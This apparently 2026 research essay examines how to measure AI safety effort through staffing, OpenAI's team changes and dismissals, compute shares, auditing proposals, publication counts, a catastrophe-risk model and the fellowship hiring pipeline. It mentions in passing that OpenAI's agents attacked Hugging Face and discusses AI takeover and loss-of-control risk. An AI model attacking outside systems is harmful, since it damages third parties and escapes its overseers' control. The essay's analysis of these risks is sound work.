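Constantin thought the real loss was that no single team had an overview of all the risks any more. That would matter for dangers that span more than one team's specialty. A model might be only moderately good at biology and at hacking, so that neither specialist is alarmed, yet be able to break into a laboratory's computers and use what it finds there. OpenAI's structure may work well enough if Jain or someone who works for her looks for such combinations, but if that is nobody's job, adding more specialists won't fix the problem.

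### Dismissals and a resignation

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later identified as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company accused them of "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". They had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not name the organisation or say what the information was.

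The three denied this in an open letter on 8 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes them as saying that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" as they used to. They also accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI replied the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

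Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three researchers shared. A company has to give outside testers some confidential information to let them examine its models, but it also has good reason to control who shares that information. The same disclosure could be ordinary cooperation or a serious leak, depending on what permission the researchers had.

Three people are 1.5% of OpenAI's safety staff if it has 200, or 20% if it has only 15, which is McAleese's figure. In either case, the effect on the remaining staff could be larger than the loss of the three. If 200 people each became 5% less productive because they were nervous about talking to colleagues or outside experts, the loss would be 10 FTE a year. The 5% is invented, but it shows that fear among staff can lead to more lost work than a dismissal, and that loss would not appear in a headcount.

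David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), an article by Digital Market Reports. His departure matters especially to outsiders, because safety reports are one of the main ways they learn what a company tested before releasing a model.

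### Does merging teams remove safety work?

OpenAI's reorganisations can remove safety work, leave it in place but make it impossible to count, or do both at different times. Suppose a company splits up a safety team of 20 and sends its members to product groups, where at first they all do the same work as before. An outsider who counts the members of safety teams would record a loss of 20 people, though no work has been lost. If their new managers have moved half of their time to product deadlines a year later, the company has lost 10 full-time equivalents of safety work, but the outsider's count doesn't change.

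There are good reasons to merge the safety and research teams. A safety researcher who sits with the people training a model can catch a problem early, when it is easy to fix, while a separate team may see the model only shortly before release. An executive who runs both teams can also order a change to the training without having to persuade another department.

That arrangement works less well when a launch date is close. A separate head of safety can tell the chief executive that a model isn't ready. Glaese is now also responsible for the research schedule, so she has to weigh that warning against it herself, and the chief executive may hear only her decision. Even if she decides well, the company depends more on her judgement than it would if two people had to argue it out in front of someone else.

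The closures of Mission Alignment and, if it happened, Preparedness seem to have made OpenAI's safety staff harder to count more than they reduced it, because OpenAI moved the people or the work elsewhere. Heidecke, Robinson and the three dismissed researchers, however, no longer do safety work at OpenAI, and several of the five held senior or specialised jobs. OpenAI can replace them, and some may do safety work somewhere else, as Leike did.

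One way to find out what a team merger changed would be to check what the former team's members work on a year later. If most still spend their time studying dangerous AI abilities, the merger mainly changed the organisation chart. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing how many full-time-equivalent staff it assigns to each kind of risk before and after a reorganisation.

OpenAI has been accused of having little interest in safety. Whether its safety staff grows with the company is a stronger test of this than a list of closed teams. Companies often close and rename teams, and OpenAI has grown so fast that it would probably have reorganised its safety staff anyway. In March OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Intelligibberish. A safety staff of 200 would fall from 4.4% of employees to 2.5% unless it grew, and keeping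 the share constant would take about 156 more people.

### The White House accord's deadline

The companies may soon have to describe their safety teams more formally. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) agreed in the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

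The commitment probably matters most for xAI, which would have to build a team almost from scratch. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could meet it with their current staff. Nvidia doesn't mainly train frontier models, but it could describe its chip verification engineers as a safety team unless someone objected.

The order of the deadlines makes the companies' numbers less likely to be comparable. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the teams must be in place, so each company will decide who belongs to its team before it knows the standards. One might include everyone who tests products, while another includes only people who study catastrophic risks.

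The Super Intelligence Force, the government body that oversees this, has started with other matters. At its first meeting in October, it commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and asked for an incident-reporting system (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Incident reports would help show whether safety work succeeds, but not how many people do it.

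A common definition could instead come from the industry. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to start their own standards body for AI safety around the end of the year, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They could agree to report FTE on a fixed date, with technical research, product safety and policy listed separately, alongside the total number of research staff. The new auditors could then ask a sample of the people on each list what they had worked on that month.

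## Compute and publications as measures of safety effort

AI agents may do most of a safety researcher's work in a given month, and a headcount leaves that work out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that the company is handing a growing share of its AI development to its own models. Two other measures might capture some of the agents' work: the share of a company's computing power (compute) that goes to safety, and the share of its publications that are about safety.

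### What a headcount means when agents do the research

In April 2026 Anthropic published the results of a safety research project that its Claude models had run from start to finish. Nine agents worked in parallel, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings on a common forum. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, they closed 97% of a performance gap in a combined 800 hours, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents' compute cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

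A headcount would include only the part of people's working time that went into setting up the project. The task suited agents, though, because it came with a score they could use to check whether they were improving, and much safety research has no such score.

Claude "led" about 26% of all AI research and development work at Anthropic in August, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise. In February the figure was below 1%, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). To get these numbers, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the answer.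 Claude's estimates of its own contribution could easily be biased, but a rise from below 1% to about 26% is hard to explain by bias alone.

If everyone had equally good agents, the ratio of safety staff to capabilities staff would still be informative. Suppose a company has 10 safety researchers and 60 capabilities researchers, and each researcher's agents do the work of four more people. The company then has the equivalent of 50 safety researchers and 300 capabilities researchers, which is still a ratio of one to six. But if each safety researcher's agents do the work of two more people and each capabilities researcher's agents do the work of ten, the equivalents are 30 and 660, and the ratio falls to one to 22 with no change in staff.

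Extra labour also helps less if there isn't enough compute to test its ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this, which he takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

Here *L* is research labour, whether human or AI, and *C* is the compute available for research. If agents quadruple a team's labour but its compute stays the same, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. For progress to become four times as fast, compute must quadruple too.

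Tadepalli was responding to a report by the testing organisation METR, which found that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute. His formula describes progress in making models better, and the exponents for safety research may be quite different. For example, reading transcripts for signs of deception takes little compute, but retraining a large model to remove the deception takes a lot.

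The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A safety team of five at such a company could do more work than today's whole field, or very little, depending on how many AI agents and how much compute it had.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research and development compute for safety research between 13 and 20 July, according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which it published on 17 September 2026. The share was about 12% for the work that AI itself carried out, according to IT之家.

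The second figure may better reflect how Anthropic divides its agents' work. Training runs use a lot of compute but involve few decisions, so they make safety's share of compute look smaller than its share of the work. Anthropic similarly said that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, and that the 6% figure therefore doesn't measure its overall effort on safety.

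Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it didn't count work that improves both safety and capabilities as safety research, and it excluded the compute that runs safety classifiers, programs that check for dangerous use. The first omission could be large, since training a model to follow instructions is this kind of mixed work. The denominator also excludes compute used to serve customers, so the 6% isn't a share of all Anthropic's compute.

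In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Li Gan (2026) estimates from Anthropic's accounts that serving paying customers took at most 27–38% of its compute spending. If customers took that much and the rest went to research and development, a rough calculation gives safety research about 4% of the total. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which is about $770 million a week. Safety research would then have used around $30 million of compute that week. At that rate, it would use $433 million, Anthropic's total compute spending in 2023, in 14 weeks.

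A small share of compute can still support a lot of safety research. When total spending quadruples in a year, safety's share can fall by half and still amount to twice as much compute as before. That counts as progress if the danger depends on how much safety research exists, but not necessarily if it depends on how far capabilities are ahead of that research.

One week is a short time to measure, because training runs start and stop. Suppose a company uses 6 units of compute on safety, 34 on capabilities experiments and 60 on training a large new model, so safety's share is 6%. When the training run ends and the company uses those 60 units to serve customers, safety's share of the remaining research compute rises to 15%, even though the researchers have done nothing differently. Anthropic published no figures for earlier weeks, so its data can't show a trend.

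Anthropic also chose the week, defined the categories and did the sorting. It described the measurements as prototypes and plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Even if the 6% were verified, we could infer little about other companies from it, because Anthropic has an unusual reputation for safety. The 6% also isn't directly comparable with the 3.4% staff share, which covers four companies and includes their salespeople.

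### OpenAI's promise of 20%

When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised to spend 20% of the compute it had secured to date on aligning superintelligent AI over four years. That figure is more than three times Anthropic's share, but the two are not directly comparable because OpenAI's was a percentage of a fixed amount.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in 2023 and put 20 of them into safety. In You's comparison, OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If its compute grew at the same rate, those 20 units would have been 7% of the total after one year, 2% after two and under 1% after three. OpenAI could have met the literal terms of its promise even as safety's share shrank this much.

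By most accounts, OpenAI didn't keep its promise. When Jan Leike resigned as the team's co-leader in May 2024, he wrote that it had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Outsiders couldn't check while the team existed, because OpenAI had published neither the total nor the amount the team received.

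### Sorting compute and checking the result

Three proposals from November 2026 aim to make such promises checkable. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants companies to slow down. He mainly argues that a company can easily evade almost any limit on AI development if it has compute that nobody is watching. For instance, a company that agreed to keep a new model away from its researchers could still let them use it on unmonitored chips.

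A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how this could work. A company would log every job that runs on its chips, with the owner, chip type, hours and the code or data involved. Software and people would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an auditor would verify them. The table gives their two invented examples, one of a company at full speed and one of a company that has deliberately slowed down.

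| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer data used in training | 66% | 20% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safety classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

At full speed, other research makes up just under 6% of all research compute, close to the share in Anthropic's week. After the slowdown, it makes up 35%. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The slowed company would roughly meet that target if all its other research were on safety and ethical use.

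The difficult step is the sorting. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also makes the model safer. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. Some of the hard ones are:

- **Customer conversations.** Answering a customer isn't research, but the company may train its next model on the conversation.
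- **Internal use of models.** A company's own agents may be testing a model for danger or improving it, and the computation looks much the same.
- **Private traffic.** Some customers have contracts under which the company keeps no record of their text, so an auditor can't read it afterwards.
- **Outside compute.** A company could move capabilities work to chips that its log doesn't cover.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that most experts would apply in the same way and that still works when companies relabel projects to get around it. They reject the simplest option, which is to call everything an AI company does capabilities work, because it would leave no room for safety research and because they want outsiders to keep their access to the models. But they would rather misclassify a harmless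 project as capabilities work than let a real capabilities project through. They also don't worry much about jobs that use little compute.

That is sensible for slowing AI down but awkward for measuring safety effort. Much real safety work would count as capabilities research, and the remaining research could include work unrelated to safety, such as narrow product development. The rule could also discourage some safety research. Suppose a company has reached its limit on capabilities compute, and a researcher has a way to make models more honest that also makes them better at programming. Her project would have to compete for compute with projects that only make models more powerful.

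Dean and Larsen would have each report describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had classed as something other than capabilities, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a tenth of that compute were mislabelled, the chance of at least one mislabelled project in the sample would be

$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%$$

If only a hundredth were mislabelled, the chance would be 26%. Someone would also have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description.

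They think the basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, the error would be small beside the 66% that goes to capabilities but larger than the 4% that goes to other research. An audit that accurate could be used to enforce a limit on capabilities, but not to detect a doubling of safety research.

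The reports could also be wrong without an executive lying. Staff might hide work from the leadership, or a company might gradually learn to describe projects in whatever way gets them into the better category. Dean and Larsen therefore want false reports to carry legal liability, which they expect would make chief executives check the numbers themselves. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they say that they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

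Despite these problems, compute is easier to audit than intentions. It is harder for a company to hide a hundred thousand chips than to give an engineer a new title. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

### What the companies publish

Publications have the advantage that anyone can count them. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke gave the titles to one of Google's Gemini models and asked how likely each item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded each safety probability to yes or no. For each company, he fitted a line that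 could bend at certain points to show how safety's share of the publications changed over time.

He was surprised to find that safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell steadily at Anthropic. He concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company dates mostly from around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it level with OpenAI.

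I'd be wary of reading that much into it, and so is Finke.

The companies' uncertainty ranges overlap or nearly overlap, and 59 posts in ten years average only about six a year. A post's title is weak evidence of what the post is about. Finke called his work an accurate measurement of something with a dubious connection to what he wanted to know.

One reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had missed. That could explain some of the decline. Finke suggested another explanation, that the people who build products such as Claude Code had begun to publish more.

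A more damaging objection is that AI companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a company does 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects a year, and publishes 8 of the first and 12 of the second. Safety makes up 40% of its publications but only 10% of its work. If competition increases and the company publishes only 4 capabilities projects the next year, safety's share of publications rises to 67%, even though the research hasn't changed. This could explain part of OpenAI's improvement. Google DeepMind, by contrast, publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with its Gemini models, which lowers safety's share.

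Companies may also keep safety research to themselves. Tan (2026) suspects that they have an "internal warehouse" of alignment science that they can't publish because it would reveal how they train their models. If he is right, publications leave out some of the safety work closest to the most capable models. Nobody outside the companies knows whether that work is enough to offset the capabilities work that also goes unpublished.

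Secrecy matters less for research as a whole, since universities publish most of what they do. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. Most of those papers predate ChatGPT, so the estimate is weak evidence about the field now.

### What would more safety compute achieve?

None of these shares measures how much safer the world would be if companies raised it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled that question mathematically. In the model, an AI company divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers while its AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI during that advance.

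| Assumption | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time from start to finish at full speed | 18 months | A worked example by the AI Futures Project |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75%, or 25% in a lower case | The same example; the lower case is Gan's |
| Split between capabilities, safety and customers | 50%, 5% and 45% | Assumed, with Anthropic's figures for comparison |
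| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Illustrative, and similar to Anthropic's recent spending |

Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later stage. The speed of learning depends on the share of compute *s* that safety receives:

$$y(s) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}$$

At the starting share of 5%, *y* is 1. Half of the learning happens without dedicated compute, for example when the company studies models it has already released. The other half depends on dedicated compute, which has diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

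Gan then lets the company take compute from customers, up to a loss of 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the 18 months. That allows a constant safety share of 14.8%, nearly three times the original. Using more of the safety compute early works better, because knowledge gained early reduces all later danger. With that timing, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the lower-risk case.

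The two results are closer to one result than they look. The model adds up the danger over time into a total *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is

$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

A fall from 75% to 51% means *H* drops from 1.39 to 0.71, and a fall from 25% to 14% means it drops from 0.29 to 0.15. Extra safety compute roughly halves *H* in both cases, largely because Gan assumed that safety research was equally effective in both.

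That effectiveness comes from a judgement, not data. The AI Futures Project had suggested that a system of outside risk assessments and government limits would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues, and worked out how productive the research would have to be to produce that reduction. He acknowledges that this choice makes safety research productive in the model. If a year of safety research would really achieve half as much, much of the extra compute would also achieve half as much.

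Gan describes his numbers as a conditional scenario rather than estimates of the probability of catastrophe, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper on agreements between countries, repeats the warning. Nobody has observed a catastrophe of this kind, or its absence under a different split of compute, so the result can't yet be compared with real outcomes.

The model is more useful for comparing where safety compute could come from. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but also delays the better models that customers are waiting for. Halving the capabilities share would delay the finish by only 4.1 months, since compute keeps growing. Gan finds that it is better to take compute from customers if they could use most of what capabilities research no longer needs at the end. But the reverse is true when research uses more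 than about 64% of compute, and Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, safety compute should come from capabilities research.

In the model, which doesn't include researchers, safety knowledge grows with safety's share of compute, as if there were always enough people or agents with good ideas for using it. A company that suddenly tripled its safety compute might find its safety team had nothing ready to run on the extra compute.

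## Hiring data: what turns concern into full-time work

Far more people worry about AI risk than work full time on reducing it. Perhaps few worried people want such a job, or plenty do but few of them have the skills. Or there may be too few jobs, and too few managers to take on new staff. More worry could make the field grow if it lacks willing people, but if it lacks managers, more worry mostly adds applicants for the same jobs.

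### Do enough people want the work?

MATS is a fellowship in which newcomers spend about three months doing AI safety research under an experienced mentor. For the summer 2026 cohort, 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). Applicants outnumbered the full-time equivalents McAleese counted in the whole field by about two to one.

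Interest has grown, though unevenly. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) gives 878 applications for the cohort three rounds earlier, so the number has since risen about two and a half times. These people all applied before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Jacob Coxon resigned, so the figures don't measure the effect of the alarm in late 2026. Adding the rounds together would also count some people more than once, since about 26% of the summer applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026).

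Employers also get many applicants. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on 25 interviews with applicants, employers and recruiters, mentions an organisation that had 670 applications for one post. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 applicants per round who immediately looked qualified.

Still, even if every MATS applicant were American, they would be fewer than one in 80,000 of the Americans who say they're concerned. Few worried people want to do the work, but there are still more of them than places. More applicants would help somewhat even if the number of places stayed the same, because a bigger pool should contain more of the best researchers. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* points out that the best researchers get much more done than their peers.

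That only works if employers can recognise the best people. In three MATS cohorts, application information accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings (MATS, 2026). A coding test that predicted who got in had almost no relationship with the ratings. These figures probably make selection look worse than it is, because only people who got in have ratings, and a test that screens out hopeless candidates can look useless among those who remain. But once the weak applications are gone, selection seems to depend a good deal on luck.

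### Which people are in short supply

In late April 2026, a newcomer to field-building (recruiting, training and funding people for AI safety) reviewed what was known about the field's hiring. They drew on all the relevant posts and documents they could find from about the previous three years, five interviews with senior operations staff, and some informal conversations. The table gives the review's main findings.

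| Type of role | Who is available | Who is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Junior researchers, with 2,000–2,500 fellows due to finish programmes in 2026 | Senior researchers, research managers, security specialists |
| Policy and governance | Several hundred fellows a year from 15–20 programmes | People who know both the technology and government; experienced political operators |
| Operations and field-building | Hundreds of applicants for many posts | Senior managers who also know the field |
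| Grantmaking | 30–60 people worldwide | Grantmakers generally, and experienced ones especially |
| Leading and founding organisations | Unclear | Probably leaders, but the evidence is anecdotal |

The shortage of senior people limits the number of junior people who can start. MATS reached the same conclusion from 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, even if there is money to hire more. For example, an organisation with ten senior researchers who can each supervise two juniors can take 20, whether 2,000 or 4,000 people apply.

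Organisations respond by hiring only people who need little supervision. They usually find them by drawing on their own experience of working with someone, or that of a colleague they trust. This makes sense for each organisation but is bad for the field, because researchers need junior jobs before they can become senior.

The lack of skills and the lack of jobs are partly the same problem. MATS's interviewees most wanted "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and drop bad ones without guidance, and people mostly learn that at work. Policy employers wanted people who know from the inside how government operates. Some policy jobs also require citizenship, a security clearance or living in Washington or Brussels, none of which a course can provide.

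The AI companies have a somewhat different shortage. Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind's safety team, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the team's main difficulty was now getting obviously useful measures adopted inside a complicated organisation, rather than working out the ideal approach. That takes senior engineers who know the company's systems, and MATS found that companies tend to fill such jobs from their existing staff, so an outsider who has completed a good fellowship may be a poor candidate. More supervisors wouldn't fix the problem at some larger organisations, which told MATS that internal limits on headcount had stopped them from hiring when they clearly could have absorbed more people.

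AI agents may make it even harder for juniors to enter the field. MATS's interviewees said juniors often accept bad AI-written code that senior engineers catch. The interviewees also expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. If a supervisor can get the same experiments from an agent, she has less reason to train a person. If fewer people are trained, the field may have trouble finding supervisors in the 2030s, assuming it still needs human ones.

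The April review has some large gaps, which its author acknowledges. It found almost no public information on what policy organisations need, and no reliable count of full-time workers for 2026. Much of the material came from MATS and Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, because they publish the most. The author had been in the field for only four months. The finding about senior researchers is well supported because it comes from the people doing the hiring, but the finding about leaders is closer to a guess.

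### What the training programmes report

The programmes differ a lot in what they offer and what they measure. ARENA runs a roughly month-long course in London on the machine-learning skills used in safety research, and ARENA (2026) surveyed everyone who took it in January and February. BlueDot's *About us* describes free online courses in AI safety, governance and biosecurity. Pivotal and GovAI run research fellowships, and GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* reports a record number of fellows. The table compares these programmes with MATS.

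| Programme | Applications and places | What people did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 applicants, 126 offers (5.7%) | About 80% of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety |
| ARENA, early 2026 | About 370 applicants for 30 places | On the last day, 4 of 29 were in hiring processes for safety jobs, and 24 were applying for such jobs or planned to |
| BlueDot | More than 10,000 people trained | 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months |
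| Pivotal | Typically accepts about 3% | 129 alumni, some at Britain's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind |
| GovAI, 2025 | 74 fellows | Destinations include Google DeepMind and the US Senate |

BlueDot's 25% can't be taken literally. A quarter of 10,000 people is 2,500, and according to BlueDot, its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, said in October that two to three thousand people work full time on making AI go well. Together, the two figures would make almost everyone in the field a BlueDot graduate who found the job within six months. More likely, "impactful roles" includes biosecurity, part-time work or short fellowships, or the 25% describes a much smaller group of graduates. BlueDot advertises the figure to people deciding whether to take a course, so it has an incentive to choose a generous definition.

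ARENA's participants thought they would have needed about nine weeks to learn alone what the course taught them in four. Their average confidence that technical safety was the right career rose only from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10. So they already wanted the work, and ARENA mainly gave them skills and contacts. ARENA surveyed them on the last day, so the results don't show how many of the 24 hopeful applicants got a job.

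MATS has followed its alumni for longer. In 2024, it asked them about their current work, and 72 of them (46%) answered. Of those, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. Among everyone asked, the share could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on how many of those who didn't answer were doing safety work. Independent research also isn't always a job, since it can mean a funded project or living on savings between applications.

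A later survey, in 2025, received 123 replies. MATS (2026) treats the results as an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to answer. Respondents said the programme had helped them with research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). The last three mostly help an employer to trust someone, so we would expect them to matter less if people lacked only skills.

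The number of fellows is also hard to reconcile with the number of jobs. If 2,000 to 2,500 people finish fellowships in 2026 and 80% of them stay, the field gains at least 1,600 workers in a year. If McAleese's count keeps growing at its past rates, the gain is only 150 to 300. Some of the gap disappears because about a fifth of fellows do more than one fellowship and many go to universities and other places that McAleese didn't count. People who leave the field also create vacancies. Even so, the 80% rate probably doesn't apply to the much larger classes of 2026. It comes from the alumni of one very selective programme, most of whom entered when there were fewer fellows to compete with.

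### From applicants to additional workers

The numbers below show what one MATS cohort might add to the field. The first two are real. The third is calculated from the 80% rate, assuming everyone accepts the offer, and the last two are based on invented assumptions.

| Step | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Received an offer | 126 | $40,800 |
| Work on AI safety later | 101 | $51,000 |
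| Wouldn't have entered the field otherwise (half) | 50 | $102,000 |
| Fill a job that would otherwise have stayed empty (half of those) | 25 | $204,000 |

The cost comes from Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS and gives $40,800 as the price of each additional fellow.

A programme may accurately report that 101 of its graduates work in safety, but it may have caused only 25 of them to do so. Graduates who would have entered the field anyway inflate the apparent effect, and selective programmes attract many such people. MATS found that references from AI safety organisations were the kind most closely linked to selection, and applicants with such references already have ties to the field. If a cohort adds 25 workers, it supplies about a fifth of the 122 newcomers needed in the earlier break-even illustration.

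The table also leaves out the jobs that MATS alumni create for other people, which count in the programme's favour. Around 10% of alumni have founded AI safety organisations or teams. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, says it almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. One organisation with 20 staff could make up for all the graduates who would have found work anyway, unless its staff left other safety jobs to join.

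MATS could fairly easily replace the invented halves with evidence by comparing its fellows with people on its waiting list who never got a place. It put 63 people on the list for summer 2026, and they were presumably almost as good as the ones it took. If 60% of those who never got a place are working on AI safety in two years, compared with 80% of the fellows, the programme's effect on entry is closer to 20 percentage points than 80.

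### Was it worry that moved them?

There are no good field-wide figures on why people entered AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* comes closest. Eighteen of its interviewees were professionals trying to enter the field, and those interviewed had an average of 15 years' experience. The motives they gave included concern about existential and catastrophic risk, a wish to use their experience, and a sense of responsibility that for some had grown with parenthood. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs.

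Worry was rarely the only factor. Some interviewees also pointed to upheaval in government, charities and large technology companies, which had put experienced people out of work. Someone who has been uneasy about AI for years and then loses her job may apply for a safety post she would otherwise have ignored.

A reader of *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* describes something similar. He worked for a grantmaker outside the field and had been vaguely concerned about AI safety for years, but he acted on it only when he saw a well-paid vacancy at Coefficient Giving on LinkedIn. He applied and was turned down. A friend there had sent him reading and careers advice, though, and he went on to take a BlueDot course. He thinks he would probably have done none of that without the friend.

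People can also enter the field without being very worried. According to the overview, many people accepted by research programmes don't care much about existential risk, and may therefore take whatever job looks best afterwards. The overview gives no numbers to support this impression, but it is plausible, since a paid research fellowship would appeal to anybody who wants a career in machine learning.

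*How did the AI safety talent pipeline come to work so well* attributes the growth since 2022 to a stock of arguments and a community that already existed when public attention arrived. The community was able to train people and direct them to useful work. This explanation fits the hiring data better than the idea that worry alone produces workers. It also fits the research on fear appeals, which found that the appeals worked better when people heard that they could do something effective.

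Surveys of fellows and graduates are seriously flawed because they leave out people who worried, tried to help and gave up. *New talent is coming to AI safety* includes a few of them. Seven of the professionals interviewed said that continuing to try no longer felt sustainable. One had gone through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. These interviewees mostly came forward after reading an earlier article on the subject, so the interviews don't show how common the experience is.

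The article estimates that 500 people completing a four-hour application spend 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, to fill one post. Even if 90% of the applications are AI-generated and take no effort, the rest take 200 hours. This is perhaps the best evidence for the claim that worry distracts by wasting effort, although calming the applicants wouldn't recover the time. Employers could recover some of it by sharing applications, which the April review suggests, or by telling strong candidates which programme to try next.

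Experienced people in particular seem to lose out. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that the main way in, the fellowship, suits beginners. A 45-year-old manager with children can't easily spend three months in Berkeley on a stipend. The field is therefore turning away some of the senior staff it lacks. But seniority elsewhere doesn't guarantee that someone can judge safety research. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

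### Money and pay

The non-profit side of the field has more money than it can easily spend. The 30 to 60 grantmakers in the April review give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If 45 grantmakers gave out $300 million, each would handle nearly $7 million. Some grantmakers say they leave promising projects unfunded because nobody has time to assess them. BlueDot has raised $71 million and plans to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year. The review predicted that a flotation of Anthropic would bring in more money than the field was ready to manage, and Anthropic has since gone public.

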